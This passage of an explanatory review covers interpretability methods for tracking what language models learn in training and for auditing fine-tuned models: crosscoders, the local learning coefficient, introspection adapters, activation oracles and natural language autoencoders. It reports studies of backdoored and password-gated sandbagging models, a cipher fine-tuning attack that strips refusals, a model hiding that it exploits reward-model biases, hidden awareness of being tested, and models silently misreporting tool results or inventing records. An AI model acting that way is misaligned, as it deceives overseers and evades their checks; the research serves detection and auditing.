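So for about 8,000 epochs, the network showed signs of a new ability that no ordinary test would have found. But nobody could have used either measure on the first run, because both rely on the five frequencies, which come from the finished network. The sum of the squared weights, which anyone can track, also fell throughout the second phase, but it doesn't show what the network is learning. Nanda and colleagues add that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures could not predict when the jump would come.

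Later research suggests that this example is less general than it seemed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts findings that networks trained with different settings learn different mechanisms for the same task, and proposes a more abstract algorithm that these mechanisms share. Progress measures don't transfer well even to similar tasks. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), a good indicator for modular addition is how few frequencies dominate the weights, while for multiplication it is how strongly the weights favour sines or cosines. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory of how the frequencies emerge from random starting weights and how networks progress all the way from memorising to generalising, but only for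 two-layer networks.

### Induction heads

The best-known case in language models is the study of induction heads by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and induction heads are attention heads that continue a sequence the model has already seen in the same text. For example, the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeats the name "Dursley", which the model reads as several tokens. After the first mention, an induction head can use the start of the name to predict the rest. The mechanism requires two heads in different layers. One adds a record of the previous token to each token's activation. The other uses these records to find what followed the current token last time, and makes the model more likely to repeat it.

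Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which for large models was perhaps 1–2% of the run. In the same window, the models became much better at using context. The researchers measured this by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, and this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the models typically gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

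This change affected enough tokens to leave a small bump in the loss curve, but the curve did not show that some predictions had become worse. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the models now predicted another and did worse on the first "Mrs Potter".

In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the benefit of context. Changing the architecture so that these heads could form more easily made the improvement in using context come earlier in training. Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence for large models, based on as few as 15 checkpoints, and ran no removal experiments on them.

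Researchers have since studied the timing in simpler settings. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) again found that the sudden fall in loss coincided with the formation of induction circuits. It also found that first-layer heads contributed directly to the answers early in training but no longer did by the end. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so a head takes about four times as long to emerge when the context is doubled. Nanda and colleagues lacked this kind of forecast, but it applies to a minimal task and a modified transformer.

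### Crosscoders across many checkpoints

Crosscoders don't require knowing the mechanism in advance. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained them on 32 of the 154 public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, using the versions of Pythia with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Each feature has a separate direction for every checkpoint, and the direction's length shrinks almost to zero where the model doesn't represent the concept. Plotting this length over training shows the feature's history.

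Suppose a feature's direction has length 0.02 at step 0, 0.05 at step 512, 0.7 at step 2,000, 1 at step 34,000 and 0.4 at the end. The concept appeared between steps 512 and 2,000, peaked near step 34,000 and had partly faded by the end. If the direction also turned, the model changed how it represents the concept.

As a check, Ge and colleagues trained probes to detect when each feature was active, using one checkpoint's activations at a time. The longer a feature's direction, the smaller the probe's error, with an average correlation of −0.87, so length is a reasonable guide to how clearly a checkpoint represents a concept. Relying on length may still place a concept's first appearance too late, because a sparsity penalty can hide a faint early version, as it did in the comparisons of base and chat models.

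Some features were present in the random starting weights and slowly decayed. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Before then, the model was mainly learning how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Around step 1,000, most features also rotated sharply, to almost a right angle from their earlier directions, and then rotated more slowly. A probe built for one checkpoint could therefore fail on another, particularly if one checkpoint comes from before step 1,000 and the other from after it.

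Features that respond to the previous token came first, mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features and features sensitive to wider context followed, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000 (roughly 20 to 200 billion tokens). This was far later than induction heads appeared in Olsson and colleagues' models. But Olsson and colleagues measured a general copying ability, while this study measured features for particular patterns, so neither date should be used to predict the timing in other models. Simple concepts tended to peak before complex ones, but the correlation was only 0.31 across 100 features. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the complexity.

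Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on just two or three checkpoints at a time, from three open models with about a billion weights each. They wanted to know which features helped a model choose the right verb form, as in "the teachers near the desk *are*". For each feature they estimated how much setting it to zero would weaken the model's preference for the right form, and compared this effect across checkpoints:

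share at checkpoint *c* = |effect at *c*| / sum of |effects| at all the checkpoints

In Pythia, a detector for the word ending "-ists" had shares of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14 after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. A detector for prepositions had shares of 0, 0.01 and 0.99 at the same points. The model relied on particular words and fragments early in training and on grammatical categories later. Its accuracy passed 90% by 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, but new features kept replacing old ones, so a model can keep changing while its test scores stay stable. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, shared features gradually replaced those specific to individual languages. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, perhaps because their rules of agreement are more complex.

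### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a single number for a whole checkpoint. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour. The LLC measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. Take all the settings near the checkpoint whose loss is within a small amount ε of the checkpoint's own. The volume they fill shrinks as ε does, roughly as

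V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the LLC.

Suppose a model has two weights, *u* and *v*, and its loss is lowest when both are zero. If the loss rises by *u*² + *v*², the good settings form a disc of area πε, and λ is 1. If it rises by (*u* + *v*)², increasing *u* and decreasing *v* by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the good settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. A lower λ means the weights have more freedom to vary and, on this view, that the solution is simpler.

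Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a space of millions of dimensions. Researchers instead take many noisy training steps from the checkpoint, with a penalty that pulls the weights back towards it, and record the loss along the way:

estimated λ = nβ · (average loss during these steps − loss at the checkpoint)

Here *n* is the number of training examples and β is a setting that controls how far the weights move. The estimate is low if the weights can move without raising the loss much.

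The theory also suggests why learning should come in stages. An idealised Bayesian learner that has seen *n* examples favours the solution with the lowest value of

n · loss + λ · log n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.30 and a λ of 20, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.29 and a λ of 50. With 10,000 examples, the simple solution has the lower total. At about 31,000 examples, the complex one's total becomes lower, and the learner switches to it quite suddenly. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian, so this is only an analogy.

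In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They estimated the LLC throughout training, treated each plateau in the curve as a boundary between stages, then looked for matching changes in the model.

| Steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
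| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | The first half of the induction circuit formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | The second half formed, and the model began to learn from context |
| 17,000–50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The stages match the model's development well, and repeat runs gave similar stages. But the LLC fell during the third stage, which the theory doesn't yet explain. The heads that would later form the induction circuit began working together during the second stage, before the model's outputs measurably changed. Hoogland and colleagues knew this from a separate measurement of those heads. The LLC curve alone would have shown only that something was happening.

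### Does it work on larger models?

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Since the true value is unknown for large transformers, they compared the estimates with how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimates tolerated less compression. When they compressed models by storing each weight in fewer bits, the relation was nearly linear over much of training. The estimates therefore seem to reflect model complexity, even if they aren't exact.

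Locating a particular mechanism is harder. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, first removed or altered parts of Pythia-1B and observed the effect, which identified 26 components that the model uses to match brackets. They then measured how tightly the loss constrained each of the model's 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. The standard estimation method failed an important check because it moved each weight by several times its usual size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer described the neighbourhood of the checkpoint.

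Ji and colleagues kept their own measurements within a region where the predictions stayed the same. As the loss became steeper around a component, the effect of removing that component usually grew (median correlation 0.51). But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced the component's own effect with the median effect across the model, so most of it reflects a trend that all the components share. A second measure, which counts the constrained directions, was more specific to each component but hardly followed the growth of the bracket circuit. At the final checkpoint, an LLC estimate made with a non-standard sampling method ranked the components much as removal did on artificial bracket strings (0.64), but far less so on brackets in natural text (0.16).

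For now, the LLC can suggest that a billion-weight model is changing, but it is a poor guide to where the change is. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, where many of the behaviours that worry developers arise.

### Using the measurements to shape training

If researchers can measure how the training data affect a model's internal structure, they can try to reverse the calculation and choose data that produce the structure they want. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, do this with susceptibilities. A susceptibility is the amount by which an internal measurement, such as the LLC of one attention head, changes when a training example gets slightly more weight. If the matrix χ contains these values for every measurement and example, a small change *dh* in the weights of the examples changes the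 measurements by

dμ = χ dh

To bring about a desired change *dμ*, researchers solve for the smallest *dh* that produces it, using a generalised inverse of χ.

Wang and Murfet first applied this to the induction circuit in the same 3-million-parameter model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. The calculation picked out mainly tokens that repeat an earlier sequence. When the researchers trained new models with no weight on these tokens, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With four times the normal weight, the heads formed sooner, and a model often had three instead of one or two.

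Their second experiment used small transformers that classify strings of brackets as correct or incorrect. The training data contained no strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a network could get every training example right by either checking the nesting or counting brackets. Testing a network on the missing strings shows which method it learned, since a network that checks nesting scores near 1 and one that counts scores near 0. The average score over 100 networks was 0.31. Wang and Murfet then added strings that, by their measurements, were hard for the nesting method, and all 100 new networks learned to count, with an average score of 0.004. Adding strings meant to be hard for the counting method raised the average to 0.50.

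The second result was a success, but not for the predicted reason. The added strings should have raised the LLC of the counting solution, but they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and lowered the nesting solution's more. The formula assumes tiny changes to the data, and these changes may have been too large. Still, both solutions classify all the added strings the same way, so the researchers changed how the networks generalise without showing them any examples on which the solutions disagree.

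A developer could not yet do this during a first run. Wang and Murfet measured models they had already trained, including networks of both kinds in the bracket experiment, and changed the data before training new ones. They leave adjusting the data during a run to future work.

### What an overseer would get from a real run

| Method | What the overseer must know first | When the signal comes |
|---|---|---|
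| Progress measures for grokking | The finished mechanism | Before the jump in accuracy, but only on a repeat run |
| Tests for induction heads | What the heads do | As the heads form |
| Crosscoders over checkpoints | Nothing specific | After training has passed the chosen checkpoints |
| LLC curve | Nothing specific | Once a plateau shows that a stage has ended |

The methods that give the earliest warnings also require the most prior knowledge. An overseer can partly get around this by studying a small model in detail and then watching for the same mechanism in a larger one, provided the larger model learns it the same way. For a behaviour nobody has seen before, crosscoders and the LLC are better suited to explaining what happened than to predicting it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, similarly distinguishes understanding how behaviours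 develop from forecasting them.

Crosscoders are practical for small models. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that comparing two checkpoints of a billion-weight model at a single layer takes about 6 hours on one A100, a data-centre chip, and comparing three takes 12. The compute required grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints, and they expect difficulties above 7 billion weights. Because a crosscoder trains on all its checkpoints together, it is awkward to use while a run is still producing new ones. Ge and colleagues suggest redesigning it to process checkpoints as they arrive. Estimating the LLC takes many extra training steps at every checkpoint, and its settings need careful tuning.

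The spacing of checkpoints also matters. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports that in two small Pythia models, features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. An overseer who saved a checkpoint after every 1% of training would miss most of those early changes.

These studies all used models far smaller than frontier models. The largest language model in the checkpoint studies has 6.9 billion weights, and Ji and colleagues cite one other application of the LLC, to a reward model with 9 billion. Developers may have studied larger models privately.

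Almost all of this evidence also comes from pretraining, whereas GPT-4o's sycophancy and the goblins arose in post-training. Ge and colleagues name post-training among the settings where their findings may not hold. Post-training might still be the easier place to start, because it can be much shorter than pretraining, as it was for Olmo 3. A developer could save checkpoints often and run a quick check on each, such as a probe for a known problem or the amplified difference from the starting model. If a check flagged something, a crosscoder trained on a few checkpoints from just before and after could show what else had changed.

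## Getting models to describe in sentences what they learned

A person still has to interpret the changes shown by feature lists, token fingerprints and complexity curves. This would be much easier if the model could describe in plain sentences what it learned in training. Models can sometimes do this unaided, but not reliably. For example, AuditBench's conversation-trained models seldom disclosed what they had learned, even before they were trained not to. Researchers have therefore tried training models to report on their own weights, and training other models to translate activations into text. With both methods, the descriptions can be convincing even when they are false.

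### Diff Interpretation Tuning

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines a task called WeightDiffQA. A method receives a model, a fine-tuned version of it and a question about how the two differ, and must answer correctly in words. Researchers can build test cases by choosing the answer first and then fine-tuning a model to make it true.

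To make a fine-tuned model labeled with, for example, the question "What topic have you been trained on?" and the answer "Harry Potter", the researchers instruct an existing language model to work Harry Potter into its replies, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on those replies. In their main experiment they made 4,760 of these models, each with its own topic and a rank-1 LoRA adapter. They also trained each model to bring up its topic only when the user's message contains a trigger. For example, one model brings up the NBA only when the message opens with a "SEP code" that begins with three particular digits.

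They then train one further LoRA adapter, *A*, to work with all the fine-tuned models. At each step they attach *A* to a fine-tuned model *M*ᵢ, ask the question *q*ᵢ, and adjust *A* so that the labelled answer *y*ᵢ becomes more likely:

loss(A) = average over i of [−log p(yᵢ | qᵢ, using Mᵢ with A attached)]

An answer with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01. The fine-tuned models stay frozen. Because the question is the same for every model, *A* can get the answers right only by using the differences between their weights. Goel and colleagues call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning.

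A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 on 100 models kept out of training. With the adapter, Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76. Without it, asking the same question scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from the model's answers to 20 varied questions scored 1.38. The adapter still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger not used in its training. In another experiment, each model learned 100 invented news stories that all expanded on one headline, and a new adapter averaged 4.22 at recovering the headlines.

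Neither adapter worked on the other's models. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models, about as poor as the scores with no adapter. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the narrow training data. They also trained an adapter to report the trigger digits instead of the topic, and it failed on all 100 test cases for each of five base models. They speculate that a model may recognise a trigger the way a computer checks a password against a scrambled copy, which is easy to do but hard to reverse. An auditor could therefore learn what a model's backdoor does without learning what triggers it.

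### Introspection adapters

In April 2026, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, applied the same idea to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and to much more varied behaviour. Their training loss has the same form, except that the adapter also practises on many differently worded questions. They prepared fine-tuned models in eight categories:

| Category | Models | Example |
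|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only when given a password |
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools whatever the subject |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to correct spelling |
| Obscured malign behaviour | 56 | Makes users unhealthily dependent, with harmless quirks as a distraction |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
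| Heuristic following | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful role-play | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign role-play | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |

An adapter trained only on correct labels still reports behaviours that a model doesn't have, so the team added a stage of preference training. They set aside 10% of the behaviours during the first stage, then used the adapter to describe models with those behaviours. A judge model scored each description from 1 to 10. For a model that gives needlessly long answers, "I have issues with response length" scores 8 under the judge's instructions, and "I sometimes communicate poorly" scores 4. The researchers paired descriptions that scored at least 7 with ones that scored at least two points lower, and used DPO to make the adapter more likely to produce the higher-scoring ones. They also paired true descriptions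 with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. After this stage, more of the adapter's reports were correct, both on familiar kinds of behaviour and on AuditBench.

AuditBench's investigator agent identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of investigations when it used the introspection adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The adapter described the behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models. Shenoy and colleagues had not trained it on any AuditBench models, or on any models trained not to confess. It did have an advantage, because the AuditBench models and the models it was trained on are all fine-tuned from the same Llama model. A developer with a different base model would have to fine-tune hundreds of models and train a new adapter, but could then use that adapter on every later fine-tune with little extra work.

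Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on an attack that is hard to detect by reading the training data. An attacker uses a company's fine-tuning service to teach a model a cipher, then trains it on harmful requests and answers written in the cipher. The model still behaves normally with ordinary text. They built nine such models, questioned them with the adapter attached, and had another language model condense the answers into five guesses. In 57.8% of attempts, the guesses included that the model no longer refused harmful requests. This happened at least once for seven of the nine models. None of the reports mentioned the cipher.

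Larger models learn to report better. On Qwen3 models, with five categories of training behaviour and no preference stage, the rate of correct reports rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size, so size helped only with the adapter.

These figures are for new behaviours from familiar categories. For the 14-billion-weight model, increasing the number of categories from one to seven raised the rate of correct reports on such behaviours from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose only from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off. OpenAI's goblins are similar to the tidal-pool quirk, so an adapter might have a good chance of reporting them, but a fault unlike anything in its training set would be much harder to report.

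The adapter seems to work mainly by getting the model to report information it already has. Adding one fixed vector to the activations at a single layer of Qwen3-14B made correct reports 2.4 times as common, and one vector is far too small to contain descriptions of hundreds of behaviours.

### Missing causes and false reports

Shenoy and colleagues also questioned a version of the model with 52 false beliefs about reward models. Its developers had trained it to act on many of these beliefs and to hide why. In answers to 100 general questions, the model revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and two without it. The adapter never revealed that the model was trying to please reward models. A reader would have learned about oddities such as adding chocolate to recipes, but would have had no explanation to help predict the other 36. This may be partly because the labels in the training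 set describe individual behaviours rather than a goal that connects dozens of them.

A more practical problem is that the adapter tends to report behaviours from its training set in models that have none of them, most of all in the original base model. Shenoy and colleagues also tried it on two sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute, after ten other methods had failed to detect the sandbagging reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' answers mentioned some form of deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of the answers from comparable AuditBench models, which do not sandbag. The details were also wrong, since the two models mostly said they needed a password, like the sandbagging models in the adapter's training set. The researchers had no harmless fine-tuned model for comparison and do not conclude that the adapter detected sandbagging.

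The adapter's reports also depend on which models it is trained on. Including the benign role-play models cut its average rate of correct reports on AuditBench's misaligned models from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because they biased the adapter toward harmless answers.

Behaviours that were already in the base model are harder to bring out. Every model the adapter trains on has the behaviour, but no label mentions it, so the adapter could learn to treat it as normal. To test this, the researchers repeated the whole procedure starting from two AuditBench models, one that praises self-described Anthropic researchers and one that hardcodes test results. The new adapters reported these behaviours 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviours were added after the adapter's training. Without an adapter, neither model ever reported its behaviour. Even 8% is useful, because model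 diffing misses such behaviours altogether.

### Changes that nobody planted

In all these tests, researchers chose a behaviour and then trained it into a model. A company that fine-tunes a customer-service model is more likely to want to know whether it has accidentally weakened the model's refusals. In August 2026, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues studied this in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, using 213 fine-tuned versions of two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B. They downloaded these versions from Hugging Face, where people had posted them for various purposes.

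They gave each model 1,523 safety test prompts in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud. A judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful compliance. They labeled each model by how much its average score differed from the original model's, on a five-step scale from "substantially safer" to "substantially riskier". They then trained introspection adapters to report these labels.

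They also changed the adapter's design. A standard introspection adapter adds its own output to the fine-tuning's contribution at each layer, but does not receive that contribution as a separate input. Their version, the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA), receives both the output of the original weights, *h*, and the fine-tuning's contribution, Δ*h*:

layer output = h + B · [A₁ norm(h), A₂ norm(Δh)]

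*A*₁ and *A*₂ compress the two inputs separately, and *B* combines the results. In the hardest test, neither the fine-tuned models nor the safety categories had appeared in training. The table shows how often each method correctly reported whether a model had become safer, become riskier or stayed the same.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest training label | 48.4% | 51.0% |
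| Probe on the model's activations | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard introspection adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| DAIA | 56.3% | 51.9% |

DAIA had a modest lead on Qwen and almost none on Gemma, while the standard adapter did worse than giving the same answer every time. Results were better with familiar categories or familiar models, but with familiar models and new categories the probe averaged higher than both adapters. Unlike a probe, the adapters can also write a report of how behaviour changed. DAIA wrote the best reports, followed by the standard adapter and then the unaided models. To find out only whether a model has become riskier, though, a developer should still run the safety tests.

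### Activation oracles

Researchers can train a separate copy of the original model to interpret activations, instead of attaching an adapter to the model under study. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train such copies to answer almost any question about an activation.

First they run the model they are studying on a text and record its activations at some of the tokens. They then write a prompt for the oracle that contains one question mark for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" As the oracle processes the prompt, they add each recorded activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the matching question mark:

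h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so the oracle can also take the difference between two models' activations, which may be much smaller than either.

The training set has about a million examples. In some, the oracle answers questions about a hidden system prompt, such as what tone it gives the assistant. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or writes up to 20 tokens that come before or after the ones whose activations were recorded. None of the activations come from a fine-tuned model. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-weight model takes about 10 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip.

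Karvonen and colleagues then gave the oracles activations from fine-tuned models and asked questions whose answers were not in the text. In the Taboo test, a model has learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In another test, models had learned invented facts about 100 people, and the oracle received activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. For the open models, it gave the right favourite food, sport or other detail about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracle failed to recover most of what they had learned. Those activations may not have contained the information in an accessible form.

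The team also used the oracle to compare models before and after fine-tuning on bad advice mixed with ordinary chat. The oracle received only the difference in activations and needed no tuning for each model. It helped an investigator agent identify the subject of the training about as well as the activation difference method of Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues did. The agent averaged 2 out of 5 with either method, which means it typically missed that the advice was bad.

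An oracle gives an answer even when it has little evidence, because its training doesn't teach it to express doubt. It can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Activations contain information about the text that produced them, so an oracle might reconstruct that text and infer the answer from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this as an obstacle to evaluating oracles. The Taboo and invented-person tests avoid the problem because their texts don't contain the answers.

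### Natural language autoencoders

Someone who asks an oracle whether a model thinks the user is Russian has already suggested an answer. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) works without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it in a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training minimises the average of

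‖h − ĥ‖²

This is the reconstruction term of an SAE, with English text in place of the list of feature strengths. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a smaller error. The researchers report quality as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average error / error from always guessing the mean activation)

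If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. The NLAs reached fractions between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable English, since a private code between the two copies would work just as well. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a piece of text and writes down what a language model would probably be thinking about at that point. A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from this style. This keeps the descriptions readable, but they begin as one model's guesses about what another is thinking.

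The method takes a lot of compute. Training an NLA for the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, and describing each activation can take up to about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and the most useful result concerned its training data. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One reply was in Russian, and the only obvious cue in the prompt was the word "vodka". But the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions kept referring to the language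 of the eventual reply long before the model used it, and almost never to other foreign languages.

The model seemed to keep treating the user as someone whose real language wasn't English. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples. The descriptions led them to a specific fault in the data, which they could confirm without relying on the NLA.

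In another investigation, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers doubted that it had planned to deceive. They checked the descriptions against an attribution graph, which estimates how features inside the model affect a particular output. The graph also showed that the model's own earlier answer had more influence than the tool's.

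They also used the NLA to check whether the model suspected it was being tested without saying so. For each conversation, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and counted the conversation as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of conversations met this standard on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in what it wrote.

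Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure responded to changes that should affect the belief. It was lower on real conversations than on tests. It rose when they steered the model towards thinking it was being tested and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged, although several of these differences were within the noise. These results make the measure useful for comparing tests, but a score of 20% doesn't mean there is a 20% chance that the model suspects it is being tested. On one test, which gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it.

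Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour by editing the descriptions. They told Opus 4.6 in its system prompt that even numbers earned a reward. When a user then asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. It then gave odd numbers much more often, so the part of the description about rewards corresponded to something that affected the answer. In a similar experiment with a rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

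They also trained an NLA on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the 52 reward-model beliefs. Investigator agents using this NLA could discover that the model was knowingly exploiting reward models' biases, the cause that the introspection adapter never revealed in Llama. The agents had no access to the training data, but the NLA began as a copy of the trained model and so had that model's knowledge in its weights. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not what connected them, and an auditor would not know in advance which layer to use.

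### Using an NLA to compare two models

An NLA describes an activation on one input, including much that training did not change. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, instead gave the verbalizer the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's. NLAs are not trained on differences, so the team first checked whether arithmetic on activations gives sensible descriptions, using analogies in the style of "king − man + woman = queen". At the best token position, 80–87% of descriptions contained the expected word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word.

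The descriptions of differences revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, so an auditor would not have to guess what to ask. An NLA built for the original model also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions without retraining, although the quality dropped noticeably for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. On models fine-tuned on bad advice, the method did better than a black-box baseline but worse than the best existing diffing methods.

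### When a fluent sentence is false

NLA descriptions sometimes contain false details. When Opus 4.6 processed a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such details are usually related to the real subject, and that claims about general themes are more reliable than names or quotations. They also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several nearby tokens. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and checking anything important by another method.

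The reconstructor is only a weak check on whether a description is true. Deleting a true claim usually hurts the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect is too noisy to judge claims one by one. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the objective itself is the problem, because a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about it. At a party, for example, "the man drinking champagne" can direct a listener to the right man even if his glass contains water. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affects the reconstruction, which is good evidence against a private code in the wording, but a false claim like the one about champagne would also survive translation.

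More training does not reliably reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat as training continued. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that made-up claims increased in the open models they studied. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, limited this increase by modeling the whole range of activations that would fit a description instead of a single best guess.

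In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a judge that rewards true claims and penalises false ones during the last 50 steps of training, and the descriptions became substantially more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid mistakes by being vague. The judge checks only claims about the text and what is likely to come next. Its instructions give neither credit nor penalty for claims about the model's inner state, the claims an auditor most needs to trust.

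Some of those claims can be tested indirectly. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases in which it invented a record without admitting it. Some of the NLA's descriptions included phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the record as fake. On honest transcripts, the judge wrongly detected signs of fabrication only about 1% of the time. The NLA also helped with information that the model could not report well itself. Qwen guessed the native language of an essay's author more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the essay. Longer training kept improving reconstruction but made the NLA worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a maths problem, so a better reconstruction score does not guarantee a more useful description.

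It can also be unclear whose knowledge a description contains. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier findings that a reader could pass existing tests of these translators using only the conversation, and that the translators often report their own knowledge instead of the other model's.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether such descriptions help to explain behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min", in 26 of 30 answers. After they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. They collected many such edits and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which ones changed the model's behaviour. Claude did no better with an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE than with the conversation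 alone.

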